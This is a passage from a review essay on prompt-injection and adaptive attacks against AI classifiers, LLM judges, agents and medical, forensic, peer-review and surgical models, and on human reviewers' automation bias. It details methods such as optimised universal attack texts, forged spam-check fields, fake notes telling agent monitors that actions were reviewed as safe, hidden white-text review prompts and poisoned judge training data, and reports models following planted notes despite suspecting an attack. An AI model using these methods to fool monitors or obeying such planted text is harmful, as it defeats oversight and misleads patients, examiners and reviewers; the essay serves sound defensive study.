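If the safe action has a probability of 0.50 and the attacker's action 0.45, the margin is 0.05 and a small shift in probability changes the verdict. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, the attacker has to shift almost half the total probability. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases with a margin of 0.1 or less, but in only five of the 497 others. In four of those five, most of the content Jev had to read was the attacker's own text. An attacker who writes a whole email therefore has an advantage over one who can only insert a line into a long report.

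The 13 out of 13 result for small margins is less striking than it looks. Wu and Lim measured the margin with the plain attack in place, so the small-margin group includes cases in which that attack had already succeeded. In all 13 cases, the attacker also had the same goal, getting emergency services sent out. Wu and Lim describe the analysis as exploratory.

Small margins fit well with human review because confidence is low when two of three options have almost equal probabilities. When the highest probability is 0.50, confidence is only 0.25, so the case would go to a person under most escalation rules. Only five of the 2,550 final test calls produced a wrong choice with a confidence of at least 0.70, and all five came from the same case.

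### One text that works on many documents

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) gave an attacker much longer to search for ways to turn Jev's correct, confident answers into wrong ones. Jev answered simple questions about documents, such as whether a news article was about sport.

The researchers first tried common prompt injections in emails, including orders to give the wrong answer and a forged copy of Jev's own output. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests, which compared each attacked email with its clean version and with versions containing harmless additions. The failure of the forged output fits Li and colleagues' explanation, because the question was whether the email mentioned a particular subject, and a forged answer does not remove the mention.

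The researchers then used a program to search for texts instead of using fixed ones. The program started with a short text at the end of the document, made many small changes to its wording and had Jev classify each version. It kept the versions that most raised the probability of the wrong answer and changed those again. The text could have at most 32 tokens and could not name the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

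With up to 2,000 queries per document, the search changed 58 of 180 answers (32%) across nine datasets. It took about two minutes and cost around ten cents per email. Most successes came after the 1,000th query, and their number was still rising when the search reached its query limit.

Next, Liu and colleagues looked for a single text that would work on a whole dataset. The program scored each candidate on ten documents, and the researchers then added the best one to documents not used in the search. The selected texts changed 114 of 264 answers (43%), while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 10% on news articles to 67% on patents. None of the texts was a command. For five of the nine texts, an explicit warning in the question to treat the document as untrusted did not reduce the effect.

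Some texts also worked on questions they were not designed for. The average success rate on another dataset was 18%, but one text found using scientific papers changed 90–100% of answers in five other datasets. Secrecy therefore offers less protection, because an attacker who cannot query a company's system can search for a text on a private copy of the same model and use it without knowing the company's questions. The attack might still fail, since most of the texts transferred poorly.

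Two of the other datasets are closer than the topic questions to a high-stakes decision such as whether to attack a building, because Jev had to judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe. Each dataset was tested with one text, which changed nine of 30 "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" in one dataset but only one of 30 in the other. The more successful text, like the forgeries in the phishing test, gave the model a conclusion to accept: it was a note stating that a reviewer had checked the actions and found them safe.

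### Why fixed attacks cannot measure robustness

The contrast between zero changes in 10,240 tests and a 43% success rate comes from what each test measures. Let *s*(*a*) be the share of correct verdicts that an attack text *a* changes. A test with a fixed list of *k* texts estimates their average:

fixed result = (*s*(*a*₁) + *s*(*a*₂) + … + *s*(*a*ₖ)) / *k*

An attacker does not need an average text. The attacker wants the best one among all the texts that the system would accept:

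worst case = the largest *s*(*a*) over all possible texts

Suppose an attacker could choose among 1,000 texts, one of which changes 43% of a model's verdicts while the rest change none. The average text changes only 0.043% of verdicts, which makes the model look very robust. A tester who picks 20 texts at random has a 98% chance of missing the dangerous one, and repeating the test 10,000 times with the same 20 texts would not help. An adaptive attacker uses the model's answers to find the dangerous text.

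Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Nasr and others, that used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against malicious prompts. The attacks got past all 12, although the papers proposing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

However, the result of an adaptive test depends on how thoroughly it searches. Wu and Lim's program tried 24 rewrites per case, and most of its progress came in the first eight. It could choose from only 72 combinations, whereas Liu and colleagues' program could alter individual words thousands of times. Li and colleagues ran a smaller search of at most eight queries per request. It succeeded on five of 50 moderation requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. A low success rate after a short search may therefore mean only that the tester stopped early, and even a long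 search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate.

Hiding the probabilities, an obvious defence, made little difference to the short search by Li and colleagues. When their program received only the final action, it succeeded on four of 50 requests against Jev and 14 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra, about as often as before. Hiding the probabilities might still slow down a longer search, since both of the longer searches used them.

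Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing systems because every system receives the same text, whereas adaptive attacks make fair comparison harder. Li and colleagues took most of their search phrases from attacks that had already worked on LLM judges, so Jev may have looked better than it would have under a search designed for it.

Small details can mislead even when the texts are fixed. In an early run, the model that translated harmful requests into Chinese silently refused 43% of them. Jev then seemed far more robust than the LLM judges, but the gap disappeared once every request had a translation.

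### Earlier attacks on LLM judges

Research on LLM judges in general suggests similar conclusions. *SECURITY IN LLM-AS-A-JUDGE* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and selected 45 for detailed review. In many of these, the judge grades another model's answers, so a successful attack raises a score instead of hiding a threat.

In one study, researchers used a small public model to find a short phrase, then added it to texts that larger models graded. The larger models inflated their scores regardless of the text's quality. This resembles the transfer between tasks that Liu and colleagues found. Models that scored one text at a time were easier to manipulate than models that compared two. Classifying a barn or an email is closer to scoring a single text, because there is normally nothing to compare it with.

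In another study, an attack optimised against the judge had success rates of 89–99%. In a third, changing only the prompt template shifted a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so test results for one prompt may not apply to the same model with another prompt.

The survey also covers attackers with far more access. In one experiment, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model. In another, the attacker could edit only the written grading criteria. The edits lowered the judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while its results on the usual validation tests stayed good. Independent evaluators rated the edited criteria as better than the originals. A person reviewing a classifier's written policy could therefore approve a sabotaged one.

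Most of these experiments used models that are several generations old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The attacks' success rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are, though the methods may still work.

One defence, relevant to the choice of reviewer, is to have several models vote on the verdict. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, used an adaptive search that succeeded in 73.8% of cases against a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, and in 19.3% against a committee of seven different models. Some of this improvement probably came from stronger models outvoting a weak one. The theorem that justifies majority voting assumes that the members err independently, and a false statement that all seven models accept as true would still pass.

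### Injection scores of frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well for the results to be informative.

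Measured success rates are higher when the attacker can try repeatedly. OpenAI also used 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in hijacking AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, describe one of these competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the Gray Swan attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one generation, but 8.5% is still far higher than the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's own test.

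The success rate of attacks on the same model can depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the figure would have passed 98% after 20 attempts. Attacks evidently failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others, so the average is a poor guide to either group.

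Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts in a web browser without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In June, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark.

The score also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and compared it with human testers on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers succeeded in 13%. A model that looks safe after human testing may therefore be much less safe against an attacker with such a tool.

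These scores measure whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction, such as an order to send someone private data, not whether a classifier gives the right verdict. GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly all of the hidden instructions in OpenAI's test, but in Li and colleagues' experiment two forged fields made it miss a third of the phishing it had previously flagged. Those fields contained no instruction for it to resist. An organisation that chooses a classifier by its injection score would be relying on a test of a different weakness.

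### From a model's score to a reviewed decision

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in testing, not the probability that an attack will succeed in real use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's own test environments. The risk in practice also depends on how often people attack, how skilled they are and what other checks the system has. For example, a mail server can verify the sender independently and delete any incoming field labelled as a spam check.

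The value of human review also depends on which cases reviewers receive. Suppose a company has people check only the emails that Jev flags, and all 100 phishing emails in a batch carry the combined forgery. Jev flags about 44. Reviewers never see the other 56, so they cannot stop them even if they make no mistakes. If the company also escalates low-confidence verdicts, reviewers might see many of the 56 or hardly any, depending on the probabilities that the forgery produces.

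None of the three studies of Jev presented the attacked material to people, so they cannot show how often a reviewer would accept the wrong verdict. That rate may differ greatly between attacks. A string of odd words could make a reader suspicious at the end of an email, but it is easier to overlook in a 50-page paper. A forged spam check may raise less suspicion because it looks routine.

An attack that changes more of the model's verdicts could therefore succeed less often once human reviewers are involved. Suppose the odd string changes 43% of verdicts, and reviewers who see the email notice the problem in 80% of those cases. Then 8.6% of the attacks succeed. If the forged check changes only 29% of verdicts but reviewers notice just 20% of the errors, about 23% succeed. The reviewers' detection rates are invented, and only experiments with people can supply real ones.

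## Attack tests in medicine, forensics and peer review

The tests of Jev used short questions about emails, requests and documents. In professional work, a model may read a patient's record, a seized disk or a scientific manuscript, and a doctor, examiner or reviewer is responsible for the result. Researchers have attacked models on all of these tasks, with results ranging from no effect to complete control of the verdict. None of the experiments had a professional review the model's output before the final decision.

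### Unsafe advice to simulated patients

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated dialogues between a patient and a model, half with an injection. The 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for a diabetic to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. When the patient asked for treatment, a program added the attacker's text to the request. In the milder scenarios this text was tailored to the patient's situation, and in the most dangerous ones it cited invented studies or guidelines.

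The model's next reply recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. The model still gave the unsafe advice in 69.4% of the attacked dialogues after the patient asked about safety.

The study reports a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36 dialogues) for the extremely harmful scenarios. But it lists five such scenarios, and running each three times on each of three models makes 45 dialogues, not 36. It reports 42 successes out of 45 (93.3%) for the next category down, so the two results are probably swapped. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

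The three models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and inexpensive even at the time. The first two gave the unsafe advice every time. Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In October 2025, the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three larger models. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs per model are enough to rule out a very low success rate but too few to measure the rate.

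Lee and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change the patient's message before it reaches the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension, so that the model receives the attacker's words as if the patient had written them. An attacker who can only plant a document seems to do less damage. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 older open models with both kinds of attack. Llama 3.1 70B gave severely harmful answers in 86.6% of cases when the injection was in the user's question and in 37.5% when it was in a retrieved document. For Qwen 2.5 72B the rates were 65.7% and 7.8%. The two tests used different medical questions, which may explain part of the gap. Planted documents still led both models to give at least moderately harmful answers in more than half of the cases.

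### False medical claims in newer models

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) put later models through a related test, though not with the same dialogues. It added one false sentence to multiple-choice medical questions. The sentence supported a wrong answer but contained no command. Across 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overturned 51.5% of the answers that had been correct. A high score on the unaltered questions gave little protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its high reasoning setting answered 83.5% of them correctly but lost 65.0% of those correct answers, while GPT-5.4 on medium answered 81.3% correctly and lost 36.1%. None of these medical tests covers GPT-6 Astra.

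The average probably overstates the damage somewhat. When clinicians, students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions, they judged the original answer still correct in only 84.3% of the reviews, so a few of the models' changed answers may have been reasonable. The rate fell to 18.7% when the models received a true sentence supporting the correct answer alongside false ones supporting the others, which suggests that a second, accurate source in the file helps.

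An attacker can mislead a model without fabricating evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared fabricated clinical evidence with a bare statement that a certain answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer in 21% of cases with the fabricated evidence and in 49% with the bare statement. The bare statement raised the share of wrong answers by 71 percentage points when it appeared to come from an authority, but by only 4 when it appeared to come from the patient, so an attacker who can imitate an official source has a large advantage.

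A doctor reading the answers would often have seen no sign of the manipulation. In a subset of 1,153 questions with no named source, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible answers did not mention the planted statement, and 61% of those gave the answer the attacker wanted. About half of the answers in this subset were therefore wrong with no sign of the cause. A monitoring model caught far more of these errors when it could read a model's full reasoning, which the providers of leading commercial models withhold.

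### Why a panel of models did not help, and a separate check did

Some medical systems have a panel of AI agents discuss a case, in the hope that they will correct each other. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tried eight attacks on two such panels, using 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model and in 26.8% and 21.7% against the two panels. With Llama 3.3 70B, they succeeded more often against the one panel tested (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

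The panels failed because their agents all read the same tampered record, a problem that limits any group working this way. Most agents in a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer for about one in five records without an attack, and for almost two-thirds with the planted text.

In one case, the panel correctly recommended a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV until the researchers added a note, attributed to an expert consensus, saying that reassurance was enough. Even with the best existing defence, notes of this type succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. The defences had mostly stopped attacks that gave orders, but this note reads like something a colleague would write.

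Sakib and colleagues then prompted the models that had followed planted text to compare that text with the patient's symptoms and test results. In 84–89% of these cases, the models rejected the text as unsupported, though they had not done so while making the decision.

The researchers based a defence on this. One model separates the patient's findings from clinical judgements such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgement supports the system's decision, another step checks each judgement against the findings alone, without access to that decision. The defence deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again. The attack success rate on the exam questions fell to between 3.7% and 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean cases. The defence worked less well on written treatment advice, where the share of harmful answers under attack fell from about 30% to between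 12% and 20%.

This method depends on true findings. An attacker who can forge a test result corrupts the evidence that the defence uses for its check.

### False statements in forensic evidence

A suspect may have written every file on a seized disk, and detectors that look for instructions miss false statements that contain no instructions. Breitinger and colleagues use the detector DataSentinel as an example. It gives a model an instruction along with the suspicious text and raises an alarm if the text makes the model abandon that instruction. A planted instruction can trigger the alarm, but a false chat log contains nothing to obey, so the model still follows DataSentinel's instruction and there is no alarm. Another defence, spotlighting, marks outside text as data. It cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2%, but a model can treat a false statement as data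 and still accept it as true.

To show what planted text can do, the researchers put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk as stand-ins for incriminating pictures. They added a note, written to look like the output of image-recognition software, that labelled the animals as triceratops and included an instruction to disregard the old label. The model received the files only as text. When asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, it answered no and cited the note. Because the note contained both a false label and an instruction, the test cannot show which of them caused the wrong answer. Of the two models tried, one resisted the attack when it could view the images.

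In one further demonstration, a note made an AI agent save to the examiner's computer a false warning that the disk was corrupt. In another, a note made the agent contact an outside server, which could alert a suspect. The model's written reasoning before this contact included the possibility that the note might be an attack, but the model still complied.

These are demonstrations, each with one reported run on Gemma 4 12B, a small model that runs on a local computer. In wider testing, larger models were misled by the notes less often, and many attacks failed only because the model never opened the planted file.

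There is also evidence that models do not always rely on what a file states. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Thornton added comments to program code claiming that someone had already audited it. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

The models may have ignored the comments partly because they could inspect the code, whereas the forensic model could not see the photographs. Access to the evidence cannot be the whole explanation, since the medical models followed notes that the patient's findings did not support. Models may also be better at finding faults in code than at questioning a diagnosis.

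### Hidden prompts in manuscripts

Researchers have tested attacks on peer review that authors had already tried. In 2025, Lin found 18 papers with hidden prompts, which ranged from a one-line demand for praise to a full outline of the desired review. Some reviewers upload manuscripts to a language model even where the rules forbid it, and authors aim the prompts at those reviewers.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid four of these prompts in tiny white type at the end of 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They also tested an adaptive attack, in which another model read the resulting review and rewrote the hidden prompt up to three times. The table gives average ratings out of 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers, without hidden prompts, an average of 5.12.

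| AI reviewer | No attack | Order to be positive | Best of four fixed prompts | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.84 | 8.83 |

A tester who tried only a simple instruction to ignore previous instructions and be positive would have declared Gemini safe, but three rounds of rewriting the prompt raised its scores almost to the maximum. GPT-5 was much more resistant, and rewriting was barely more effective than the best fixed prompt. Asking the AI reviewer to look for injections reduced the effect considerably, but an attacker who wrote prompts to evade that check recovered part of it.

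Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested ten models on 1,000 ICLR papers with two short injected texts. One praised the paper and asked for high scores, and the other did the reverse. GPT-5 mini recommended acceptance for 54% of the papers without an injection, 100% with the positive text and 0% with the negative one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 94%, 100% and 0%. Because Gemini accepted nearly every paper without an injection, only the negative text shows how much the attacker could change its recommendations.

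Gemini followed a simple request in Keuper's test but resisted one in the other study. This may be because Keuper placed the text before the paper, where a model might mistake it for the user's own request. Three open models hardly reacted to either text. They also failed to use the rating scale in more than half of their reviews, so they may have resisted the attack only because they follow instructions poorly in general.

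Whether a hidden prompt reaches the model depends on the software that reads the file. In Keuper's tests, ChatGPT's website passed white and tiny text to the model, while Gemini's did not, apparently because it converts pages to images first. This conversion is an easy defence against text that people cannot see, but it does nothing about false claims in visible text. ICLR banned hidden prompts for its 2026 conference.

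### Words placed over images

An attacker can also add text to an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) placed false text over surgical videos and asked four models questions such as whether the patient was bleeding. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy across all tasks fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust of the four, and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Text shown only briefly at the start or end reduced accuracy less.

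The attack could hide real bleeding or cause false alarms. A false "No bleeding detected" on the screen cut the share of real bleeds that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised from 100% to 77%. A false report of bleeding lowered its accuracy on clips without bleeding from 90% to 67%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 3%. These figures come from only ten clips with bleeding and ten without.

The researchers also disguised the text as information from the surgical equipment. The disguised text impaired o4-mini-high as much as the plain overlay did, but it hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still recognised 93% of the bleeds.

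The surgical tests used only digital overlays. To add one in a hospital, an attacker would have to break into the connection between the camera and the model. A printed sign needs no such access, as Ling and colleagues showed with text on ordinary objects. But because the surgical tests used no printed signs, they can't show how well a sign on a barn would work from a drone's height, at an angle or in poor light.

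### Manipulation for profit, and injections that backfire

Companies have begun to use prompt injection for marketing. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) cites a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to bias the recommendations of AI assistants with instructions hidden in links. Together with the 18 manuscripts, this is good evidence that people attempt such manipulation outside laboratories when they have something to gain. The count does not show how often the attempts worked, and recommending a product is very different from making a decision about a patient or a target.

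Paeng found that the same trick can hurt the company that uses it. Models read 40 documents about wireless earbuds and ranked the products. In one of the four documents about Edifier, a little-known brand, Paeng inserted an instruction to recommend it. GPT-4o-mini then placed the Edifier product in its top two in 40% of trials, up from 17%. The rate fell from 54% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change.

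When Paeng lengthened the document and added other persuasion tricks, such as a false claim of expertise, Opus never put the product in its top two in 50 trials. Without the document, it put the product in its top two in 28% of trials. The manipulated document therefore seems to have damaged the brand's standing, even though the three other documents about it were unchanged.

In another version, Opus had to state whether each document contained an injection before it ranked the products. It found the injection every time, and in 96% of trials it wrote that it would judge every product on its merits. The product still reached the top two in only 4% of trials, so a reviewer would have been wrong to rely on that statement.

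A company could exploit this by planting a clumsy injection in material about a competitor, so that the model marks the competitor down. In the village, someone who wants to discredit a truthful resident could slip a hidden command into the resident's report about the barn. Detecting an injection does not reveal who wrote it, so a system that automatically discounts everything from the apparent source may help the saboteur.

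So far this is only a possibility. Paeng used a fixed set of documents, all in Korean, and did not attack a working search system. The drop was also smaller for Apple and Samsung earbuds, and the drop for Samsung's could have been due to chance.

### What a human reviewer could have noticed

All of these attacks place text where the model expects ordinary material, but they differ in what they leave for a person to find.

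| Task | Location of the attacker's text | What could expose the error | What a person would normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient dialogue | The patient's message, altered on the way to the model | Medical knowledge | Only the unsafe advice |
| Medical record | A note among genuine notes | Symptoms and test results | A routine-looking note |
| Forensic examination | A file on the suspect's disk | The photographs | The note and photographs, if the examiner opens them |
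| Peer review | White text in a PDF | The quality of the paper | An ordinary manuscript and a glowing review |
| Surgical video | Words over the image | The operation itself | The patient, and perhaps the words |
| Product ranking | One of several documents | The other documents | A ranking without the product |

People took part in some of the studies, but not as overseers. The clinicians on the *MedMisBench* panel checked the questions and rated how harmful the misled answers could be, and two medical experts scored answers for *MPIB*. They were grading test material, so their work does not show whether a busy doctor would notice the same errors. The human ratings in the peer-review studies came from the conference's original reviewers, who had read the papers without the hidden text. Lee and colleagues list the lack of clinician oversight as a limitation of their study, and Breitinger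 and colleagues did not test examiners.

Even so, proposals for medical security rely heavily on such people. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a clinician or administrator approve every high-impact action, such as a change to a patient's record. It calls this the most critical layer of protection but does not test it. Human approval is probably much more useful for some tasks than for others. A surgeon watching the operation can see bleeding whatever the model reports, but a forensic examiner with a full disk to search may depend on the model to decide which files to open.

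## Experiments on people who receive wrong advice

Whether human approval protects anyone depends on how often reviewers accept a wrong verdict, which the attack studies did not measure. Political scientists and medical researchers measure it by giving people a task and advice that the experimenters know is wrong, then counting how many follow it. The results vary widely. False alarms from an AI did not sway very experienced readers of brain scans in one experiment, but wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of very experienced readers of breast X-rays in another.

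### The aircraft-identification task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide told them which features to compare, such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with part of the aircraft covered and seven or ten seconds to look.

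In each test round, the participant gave a first answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The experimenters randomly varied the type of adviser, whether the adviser was described as having "extensive testing and training" or as still in training, and whether the advice was right. One round in nine had no advice. All the combinations came up about equally often, so roughly half of the advice was wrong. Participants did not know this, or that the supposedly well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

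People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on what Horowitz and Kahn call AI background, an index of a person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. In their account, complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge see its limits.

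The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall from 25% to 16% could therefore reflect either better judgement or stubbornness. A separate result for participants who had done badly in practice is more informative. About half of the changes were improvements among those with little AI background, which is no better than chance, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. However, few people scored near the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully.

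Participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than the 50% they would have got by guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training, so calling this a bias is a little harsh. Participants also changed their answers most often for a well-trained human analyst, not for a well-trained AI. The experiment therefore partly measured an ordinary willingness to take advice.

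People also take uninformative advice when the simulated stakes are higher. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians. A robot disagreed with them at random, and participants reversed their identifications in response.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz repeated the aircraft task with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares 236 cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

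| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted share of rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals of 516 and 1,592 appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. Both figures roughly double in a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice. The groups still differ clearly, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4–12.1% for the cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public.

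Even the higher figures count only people who first gave the right answer and then abandoned it, but a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the machine also lets the error through. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, and people who already agreed with wrong advice kept their answer, the cadets' final answer would be wrong in about 31% of the rounds with wrong advice (23% wrong from the start and 8% switched). For the public, it would be wrong in about 66% (48% and 18%). This estimate is rough because the test rounds were harder than practice, but it suggests that most of the cadets' advantage as reviewers came from being better at recognising aircraft, and a smaller part from resisting the AI.

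The researchers excluded the harder rounds from this analysis. Those rounds hid one feature of the aircraft completely, so participants could not check the advice against the picture. The exclusion makes sense for measuring bias, because people can't be blamed for trusting advice they cannot check. But it removes the most worrying cases for oversight under attack, since an adversary who hides the evidence leaves the reviewer equally unable to check the advice.

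### Whether training explains the cadets' results

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and doubted its accuracy more. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively trained as for one described as still in training, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but this could not have made them more accurate, because the description of the adviser's training was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

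The regression did not show that people who knew more about AI followed wrong advice less often than others in the same group, as they should have if that knowledge protected them. Some other part of a cadet's education may matter, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, but the experiment did not measure it.

Skill at the task is a rival explanation. In the nine-country survey, people with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got every practice round wrong. The West Point regression still found a gap of about ten percentage points with practice scores held constant, but this adjustment removes only part of the influence of skill, because a score from five two-way choices also depends on luck. If all the participants in the large survey had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation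 of about 1.12. The actual figure was 1.21, so most of the variation was probably luck.

Another problem is that the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become widely known. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. That may be true of identification, but the experiment also measures trust, which three years of news about chatbots and their mistakes could have changed.

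The groups differed in motivation too. The cadets were training for a career in which they might have to make such decisions, and fewer than half of those invited took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The public sample came from nine countries and had no comparable reason to care about the aircraft. To test the effect of training, researchers would need to train a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets and then give both halves the same task in the same month.

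### Rejecting correct advice

A reviewer can do as much harm by distrusting a good system as by trusting a bad one. *What is Human in Judgment?* mentions the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down in 1988.

In the aircraft task, the rate of algorithm aversion was 44.4% among the cadets and 45.1% among the public. The researchers conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

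The numbers do not support the comparison. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and the study counts 229 of these as rejections. If cadets were right 77% of the time, they would already have given the correct answer in about 199 of the 258, and the study seems to count those unchanged answers as rejections. That leaves around 30 real rejections among the 59 rounds in which a cadet was wrong and the AI was right. A small change in the assumed accuracy would shift this estimate a great deal. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

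In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for abnormal tissue in the gullet with an AI's help. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis. Correct suggestions led them to correct a wrong first diagnosis in only about 8% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. This is hard to explain by distrust alone, and they may have been reconsidering a difficult image.

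### Doctors who received planted errors

The aircraft experiments used one-line advice and mostly unskilled participants. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) instead tested 44 doctors registered in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources.

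Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the doctors had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each case, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

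The average score was 84.9% with the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

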